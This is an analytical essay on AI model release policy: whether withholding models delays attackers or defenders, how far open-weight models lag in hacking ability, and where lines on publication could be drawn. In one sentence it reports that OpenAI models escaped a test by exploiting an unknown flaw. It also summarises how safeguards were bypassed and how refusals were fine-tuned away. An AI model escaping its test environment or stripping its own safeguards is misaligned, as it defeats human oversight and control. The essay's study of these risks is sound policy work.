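Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for pessimism doesn't apply to an AI model that attacks software, because programmers can patch the systems it targets. If AI can also write the patches, defenders have more resources for finding solutions than Shevlane and Dafoe could have assumed in 2020. To that extent, AI has weakened their conclusion for software.

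Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of disclosure concerned individual flaws that software makers had already had time to respond to. But a released model that finds flaws lets its users discover new ones in program after program, and each needs its own patch. Nobody can give every software maker advance notice of flaws that the model has not found yet.

Writing a patch is also only part of the work, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing shows. AI has made it easier to find a solution, so the effort needed to check and distribute it now matters more.

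Some defenders can fix flaws much more easily than others. OpenAI models escaped from a test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw, and JFrog fixed it by the end of July. Willison (2026) found eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes for a single version. JFrog controls its own code and responded quickly, though a credit for finding a flaw doesn't show that AI wrote the fix. A hospital with old equipment, by contrast, may have no update to install.

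Wide release can help defenders by involving more maintainers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that additional maintainers bring knowledge of different programs, languages and settings, which a few selected defenders would lack even if they ran many copies of the same model. A volunteer who looks after an obscure program may be the only person able to judge whether a patch is right. But a criminal can use the model immediately, while the volunteer's patch protects nobody until users install it.

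The 2020 conclusion is therefore weakest for online services and software that updates automatically, where one company can fix a flaw for nearly everyone. It remains much stronger for neglected software and equipment that is hard to update. It is almost unchanged for cloned voices and pathogens, because software patches don't protect against either. Before releasing a model that is good at attacking software, a developer should check how many vulnerable machines have been patched, which is a better measure of protection than the number of flaws the model has found.

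## Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get what it offers. A foreign intelligence agency may have several other ways, while a petty criminal or the security team at a small hospital may have none. Anyone who claims that withholding gains time therefore has to say whom it delays and for how long.

Withholding delays someone until they get a substitute, meaning another model or method that gives them an adequate version of the withheld capability. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. For example, a model that writes convincing phishing emails may be no help in breaking into a server.

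### Routes to a substitute

The table groups the routes listed in Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which treats the problem mathematically.

| Route | What it takes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Skilled researchers, data and computing power | Rival laboratories and rich states |
| Theft | A break-in or a disloyal employee | Mainly intelligence agencies and skilled criminals |
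| Distillation | Many answers from the withheld model, and a good model to train on them | Laboratories that are already fairly advanced |
| Resold access | Money and a middleman with an account | Anyone willing to break the developer's terms |
| A rival's release | Hardware to run the model, or a company that rents it out | Nearly everyone |

The first four routes need money, skill or a willingness to break rules, and a law-abiding defender usually lacks at least one of these. A state agency can steal a model or buy access under a false name, but a hospital will do neither. Withholding can therefore delay defenders longer than it delays some of the attackers it is meant to stop.

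There is little public evidence of how often theft or resale succeeds, since the people involved have good reason to keep quiet. Releases are much easier to date. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

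*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and advertising of the release. GLM-5.2 was an incomplete substitute for Fable 5, because it performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released in February. But defenders who relied on Fable 5 lost access immediately, and attackers who were already using something else were unaffected.

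### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI described this training only in general terms and kept the weights private. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made that reasoning hard to copy.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, a paper explaining the training, and six smaller models distilled from R1. It didn't publish the training data or the full training code. Hugging Face soon started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild what was missing, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played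 a number game.

The gap between the two releases was 130 days. Counting from the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, it was less than seven weeks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also gets 130 days using a different method, which measures from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open model on a general index to the day the open model's weights came out.

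OpenAI's secrecy about its method therefore delayed a laboratory as capable as DeepSeek only briefly. The release of o1 may even have helped rivals by showing that the approach worked, which is one of the hazards Bostrom described. The delay was just as short for people who couldn't train such a model themselves, because they could download DeepSeek's model once it was released.

### How far open models trail in hacking

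A general index can't show how long a particular dangerous capability stays out of reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

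AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, which ranged in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The upper end of the estimate comes from this gap.

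The range describes the best open model better than open models in general. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it was released. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has few of them. They had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

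Price matters as well as capability. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and may prefer the weaker model, at least for targets where repeated attempts help.

Both open models had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's most important caveat was that the July estimate couldn't show how long open models would take to make the same jump.

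### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the next leading open model, on 16 July 2026, offered hosted access the same day and promised the weights by 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). It released the weights on that date, eleven days after the launch, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Few people could run K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes even at about four bits each. To run it efficiently, Moonshot AI recommends linking at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. This isn't a strict minimum, but a small hospital won't have anything close to it. By contrast, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

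The hardware requirement delays people less than it seems to, because once the weights are public, any cloud company can host K3 and sell access to it. But a defender who rents access has to send sensitive material to somebody else's computers. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself. An attacker who rents access runs the risk that the host might notice the attack. Those who own the hardware, such as states, big companies and universities with large clusters, gain most from a very large open model.

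K3 was also a much better substitute for some purposes than for others. Raschka puts it only 95 days behind closed models in general capability when its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much wider gap in hacking. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running commands of its own choosing, on any of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's code, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

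Distillation might explain the difference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests, so answers to them would have been scarce in the training data. If this is right, a developer can slow the spread of a skill that its safeguards block, even while rivals copy the rest of the model. But the accusation is unproven, and a rival that had copied nothing would also look weak just after the closed models made a large jump.

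### How quickly the gap closed

Whatever held K3 back didn't hold open models back for long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and were explaining why Anthropic had restricted its own model. Barry was more cautious in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. He placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted from August, that would be before Mythos Preview existed.

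The clearest result came on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest open model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users since June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, so people whom Anthropic would have turned away could download a model with comparable hacking ability about five months after Mythos 5's restricted release. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

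AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, so it had persisted through the jump that the July estimate couldn't account for. But a steady gap is little comfort when freely available capability keeps rising, because an open model may be able to do serious damage five months after a closed model first can.

A country can do little to lengthen the gap by restricting only its own open models if they aren't the leading ones. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in early December, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding Ergo would not have delayed anyone who could use Kimi instead.

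Raschka's figures also show why a single estimate of the gap can mislead, since the gap grows until a better open model narrows it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December, when it was still the best open model. Laboratories may also reach a capability long before they sell it, in which case withholding has already gained some time before the count begins.

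### Who gets a substitute first

Commey models mathematically how these delays affect different groups. In this analysis, a laboratory already has a dual-use AI model and must choose one of four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by a public release, safeguarded open weights, or minimally restricted open weights.

While a laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes. Defenders can too, though they often have fewer ways to do so. Opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, and their numbers grow as access gets easier.

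Commey assumes that the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate. At a rate of *r* per year, the chance of finding one within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*rt*), and the average wait is 1/*r* years. The rates for separate routes add up, so if an adversary had a rate of 0.30 from theft and 0.65 from rivals' releases, for example, the total would be 0.95.

The baseline rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year of withholding, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the model would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. Restriction favours whichever group finds substitutes faster, because the other group depends more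 on the release.

The result also holds over a longer period. If the model discounts the future at a rate *d*, a group can expect *r*/(*d*(*r* + *d*)) discounted years with the capability. With *d* at 0.35, adversaries can expect 2.09 such years under withholding and defenders 1.90. Each group could expect 2.86 under immediate release, so withholding reduces defenders' time with the capability more than adversaries'.

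Different rates can reverse this. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, release adds 82 percentage points for adversaries after a year and only 22 for defenders. If a model is more useful for attack than for defence, release may also help adversaries more than defenders, even if adversaries would have found a substitute sooner.

Opportunists can reverse the ranking too. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. In the baseline, if each added point does as much good among defenders as it does harm among sophisticated adversaries, release comes out 11 points ahead after a year (50 minus 39). But opportunists gain almost 100 points. If each of those does even an eighth as much harm as a sophisticated adversary's, they subtract about 12 points and release comes out behind. A developer can therefore be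 right that withholding barely slows a hostile state and still have a good reason to withhold.

The calculation assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which poorly describes a rival's open release. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, everyone could download it the same day. Commey acknowledges that the calculation omits such common shocks, but they are the route to substitutes with the best public evidence.

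Accounting for comparable open releases would weaken the arguments both for and against withholding a model. Defenders without access to the withheld model would wait only until the next such release, so withholding would harm them less than the baseline suggests. Opportunists would wait only that long too, so withholding would prevent less misuse. The remaining differences would be in who can run the model and use it well.

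### Whether defenders are ready in time

Commey also works out how likely a defender-first window is to succeed. Let *m* be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and *t* the length of the window in years. The probability that defenders deploy before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes is then:

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

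The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that either group finishes before the window closes.

If defenders are slow and adversaries are fast, with *m* at 0.5 and *s* at 4, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. For a one-year window, the first part is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so the probability is 0.11. With Commey's baseline rates, *m* is 2.5 and *s* is 0.95, so defenders need about five months and adversaries nearly thirteen. The two parts are then 0.725 and 0.968, and the probability is 0.70.

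The slow defenders would gain almost nothing from a longer window. Even if it never closed, they would have only about an 11% chance of finishing before adversaries. Doubling their speed would raise that to 20%. So when a developer announces a twelve-month window, readers still know very little about how much protection it offers.

Both speeds are hard to know. In the baseline, adversaries wait an average of nearly thirteen months, much longer than the gap AISI measured. If the average is instead five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, the fast defenders' chance over a year falls from 70% to 53%.

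That figure depends on the model's assumption of a constant rate, under which a substitute is as likely to arrive in the first week as in any later week. Open models have tended to arrive after a lag of several months. If a substitute always arrived after exactly five and a half months, the same defenders would succeed 68% of the time, because no substitute would arrive in the early months. The constant rate may therefore understate how much short windows help defenders, at least where a rival's release is the main route. It isn't obvious that it does so for theft, which could happen on the first day.

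The defenders' speed must account for the time users take to install the protection. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. With $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that could steal a visitor's passwords. It succeeded against six recent releases. A published patch can help attackers before it protects users, so counting it as deployed on publication would overstate *m*.

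A single rate also hides large differences between defenders. Project Glasswing showed that a window long enough for a software company may be too short to help a volunteer.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares all four policies by adding up their benefits, the harm from misuse, and a one-time penalty for releasing something nobody can recall. With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

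The baseline numbers are only illustrative, so Commey also varied thirteen inputs together and tested 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, without evidence that one combination was more likely than another, so these shares are not the probabilities that each policy is right. The shares also depend on the ranges chosen. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access fell to 7.7%.

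The table shows how often controlled access was best when an input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its original range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Cost if controlled access itself fails or suffers abuse | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| How fast adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

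How fast adversaries find substitutes matters, but opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access matter more. The two sides usually argue about whether China or a criminal gang will soon have the same model anyway, but even a perfect answer would leave much of the decision to withhold it unresolved.

In these tests, Commey varies the size of the benefits from openness but always ranks the policies in the same order, with minimally restricted weights bringing the most benefit and controlled access the least. Commey also assumes that everyone can use released weights immediately. A separate test added delays between release and effective use. Immediate safeguarded release then beat the defender-first window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

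The most successful policy may be one that few developers follow. Across the combinations, Commey assumes that default safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks. Laboratory refusals don't directly measure deterrence, since some opportunists give up easily. But for hacking, at least, K3.1 Pro looks more like a minimally restricted release, the policy that came last.

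Better estimates would need data that nobody has yet collected. Commey lists six missing measurements:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
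- how much protection wider participation adds, and whether it costs less to turn the capability into attacks or into defences;
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own systems.

AISI's figures measure the time between two releases, not the time a particular adversary needs to obtain and use a model, so they don't fill the first gap. A spy agency might steal a model in its first week, and a gang might take months to learn how to use one it could have downloaded on the first day. Adversaries won't report either date, but developers of hosted models could start publishing how often they turn defenders away and how long those defenders wait for an exception, since both figures should be in their records.

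## Can a line be drawn for general-purpose AI?

Someone deciding whether to publish a recipe for making a pathogen more deadly can usually tell if it is dangerous. The recipe has few other uses, a virologist can judge what harm it could do, and almost all other research can continue if it is withheld.

Asking whether a paper spreads a dangerous capability is much less useful when the paper describes a better way of training AI models. Suppose researchers find a method that cuts the computing power needed for training by two-thirds. Their paper mentions neither viruses nor hacking, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content will find none. But the method reduces the computing power needed to develop every capability, from translation and medical advice to hacking and weapons design. If the reviewer instead counts everything the method could contribute to, nearly every advance in the field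 looks dangerous.

A capability that sounds specialised can depend mostly on general skill. OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as good at hacking as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Research on making AI agents better organised could fix these failures even if it did not deal with hacking.

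A line could depend on a publication's subject, what the researchers release, what a model can do in tests, or how much risk the release adds. All four are hard to apply to general training methods, because the harm comes from the models other people later train with them.

### How a better method spreads capabilities

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper and training methods improved.

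An AI model's performance *p* can be written as *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)), where *i* is the number of dollars a developer invests, *f*<sub>h</sub> is the computing power that money buys on available hardware, and *f*<sub>a</sub> is the performance the training method gets from that computing power. Better hardware or methods have an access effect, in which a given performance costs less and more actors can reach it, and a performance effect, in which the same money buys higher performance. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and spread to others later.

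Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train and a group has $10 million. If the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, the group can afford the capability after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If a laboratory publishes a method that immediately cuts the cost to a third, or about $33 million, and the usual trend continues, the wait falls to about 1.1 years.

The paper contains a year's worth of ordinary progress, so it saves a year for anyone who would otherwise have waited at least that long.

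| Group's budget | Wait without the paper | Wait with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.6 years | None |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 5.3 years |

A developer with $100 million doesn't have to wait. With the new method, it can build a model that would previously have cost $300 million, and that model may have dangerous capabilities nobody has seen before. Pilz and colleagues see a possible advantage, because leading developers could use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models spread. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

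If the laboratory keeps the method secret, other developers lose the access effect, but it still gets the performance effect and extends its lead. Secrecy about general methods therefore slows proliferation partly by concentrating power.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes the method. If a rival would have published it six months later, the earlier paper makes no difference to the $10 million group, which couldn't afford the capability for another 1.1 years anyway. The $50 million group would gain the full six months. As with the Goldilocks zone, publication matters most to people who are close to having the capability.

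### How fast training is getting cheaper

Nobody knows with much precision how fast the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same point on the scale. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall per year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Much of the uncertainty arises because they had to estimate the value of extra computing power from only three families of models.

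Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, though its author admits the guess could easily change. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, gives a higher figure. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once another developer has reached it.

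Chips are improving too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If training costs follow chip prices, the two rates multiply.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Yearly fall in cost, with better chips | Time for $100 million to become $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 3× | 25 months |
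| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 9× | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 15× | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 75× | 6 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 89× | 6 months |

The worked example, with its yearly tripling, is therefore close to the slow end of these estimates.

However, average rates of algorithmic progress may exaggerate how much small developers gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an earlier design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of computing power more than they have helped smaller ones.

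In the worked example, a method that makes a huge training run three times as efficient might make a $10 million run only 1.5 times as efficient. The group's wait would then fall from 2.1 years to 1.7, rather than to the 1.1 years that a threefold gain would give.

Epoch AI finds this evidence suggestive but points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times more computing power. Better data may also explain much of the recent progress, and small developers can benefit from some of those gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities but took only 3% as much computing power to train. Given this disagreement, a reviewer can't confidently estimate how many months a particular paper would save a particular group.

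### Drawing the line by subject

The simplest rule would let researchers publish freely except on a few sensitive subjects, such as making viruses more transmissible or attacking power grids. This works best when the danger lies in a specific fact or procedure. In Microsoft's study of DNA screening, for example, biosecurity experts could review the data and restrict the most dangerous parts. A conference could apply the rule by searching submissions for certain terms and sending the matches to specialists, which would leave most authors unaffected.

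The transformer is a counterexample. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced it, tested it mainly on translation, so this rule would not have sent the paper to a specialist in biology or security. Models that write attacks on software now use the same design.

The rule also covers work that defenders need. A paper on finding flaws in hospital equipment is about hacking whether a criminal uses it to attack the hospital or the hospital's own engineer uses it to fix the flaws. The paper's subject helps identify who should review it but gives those reviewers little basis for a decision.

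A general-purpose model is even harder to sort by subject because it covers nearly every subject. Its developer has to test it for dangerous abilities or try to keep dangerous material out of its training data.

### Drawing the line by what is released

Another rule would let researchers publish papers and code but require a review before they release weights. This rule is easy to apply because anyone can see whether a model is available to download. Releasing weights can also save a group much more time than publishing a paper. In the worked example, the paper saves a group with $100,000 one year out of 6.3, while a finished model with the capability would save all 6.3 years, provided the group could run it.

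Many models are harmless, and some are far easier to run than others. Kimi K3 needs a large cluster of chips to run efficiently. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model that runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts people as having effective access to a model only when they also have what they need to use it, such as computing power. A rule based only on whether a model's weights are public would treat these two models alike.

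A paper's influence can also outlast that of released weights. Better models soon overtake a set of weights, but developers can apply a published training method, such as the one behind DeepSeek's R1, to each new model they train. A rule that restricted only weights would not affect the threefold gain in the example.

Researchers can apply this line within a single project. Wallace and colleagues published a general account of how they trained gpt-oss for dangerous tasks, but kept the resulting models' weights private. They judged that the benefit of being open about the tests outweighed the help the account would give attackers.

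### Drawing the line by measured capability

Tests of what a model can do relate more directly to the harm people fear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for several kinds of capability. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

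A developer can meet these requirements for a hosted model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring its use. Neither protects an open-weight model from someone willing to modify it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model, meaning train it further, until it reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

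Wallace and colleagues played the part of attackers with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They began by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to browse the web and work through specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles like those in security competitions.

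They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run some of the biology tests. Of the three open models, only DeepSeek's was available in time for those tests.

| Test | How the adversarially trained gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
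| Four biology tests chosen by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test and below it on the others; generally the best of the open models |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3; the extra training made no clear difference |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No success without hints, the same as o3 |

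OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, concluded that the model did not reach the High capability level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before adversarial training. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a much better test than measuring how often the released version refused, which is how developers had usually estimated the risks of open models. It was also cautious in one respect, because the team didn't give the rival open models the same adversarial training and so probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was judging its own product, most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and attackers might have found better training data or tools.

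Test results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. A year later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Open models have trailed closed ones in hacking by months, so developers of open models may soon have to decide whether to release one with similar abilities.

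Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta rates a model's risk before adding safeguards and takes the planned form of release into account. If it later releases a closed model openly, it must update its published risk report.

That update matters because a safety finding for a hosted model may not hold for a downloaded copy. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had made the risks acceptable for release in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. In August, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now speaks for Meta, cited security and performance, according to Kitson's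 *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

Capability tests are of limited use for general methods because researchers can test only the models they train, and the danger may come from a much larger model that someone else later trains with the same method. The amount of computing power used in training is easier to measure than capability, but Kembery warned in 2024 that small, efficient models could fall below any limit based on it. Every published gain in efficiency adds to this problem by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability.

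### Drawing the line by marginal risk

A line based on marginal risk avoids withholding what attackers already have. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerned marginal risk, and the existence of comparable open models favoured release.

As with GPT-2's staged release, small increases can add up, even when they come from different developers. In the SecureBio tests, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek's model by about four points. If each new open model beat the best existing one by four points on a test of dangerous biology, five releases would add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

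Marginal reasoning can also weaken a capability threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. This makes sense if the rival's model already gives attackers everything they could get from OpenAI's. But the policy also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards.

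To apply this line, a developer would estimate what a release adds for each group that might misuse it. It could limit the build-up of small increases by using a fixed baseline, for example by comparing every release over the next two years with the open models available today.

For a general method, the marginal risk is the time that publication saves each dangerous group, as in the worked example. This gives reviewers something definite to estimate, but their estimate could easily be wrong by a year or more.

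### Can developers remove the dangerous part?

Developers could release general-purpose models more freely if they could remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. The most direct way is to leave that knowledge out of the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. They used a keyword search to find text about biology that could be misused. About 92% of the documents passed immediately. In one version of the filter, they removed the rest. In another, they used a small model to check some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

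The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects, and their general abilities were unaffected. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models were substantially resistant to this, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

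However, the filtering did not protect against misuse when the model received the missing information along with the question, as it might from a search engine. None of the defences the team tested withstood an attack that combined supplying this information with further training. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, and the team used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. It is therefore uncertain how well the method would work on a model that could infer the missing information.

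OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving the biology data. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. Wallace and colleagues add that if removing the other half made little difference, attackers might not gain much by putting it back.

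Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads and generates DNA, is a more specialised case. It was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of the training data. The resulting model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect those viruses.

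Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protection held up in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Further training quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge, especially about viruses closely related to those in the new data, but much less about more distant groups. They also found that the original model still contained some useful information about the excluded viruses, and concluded that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

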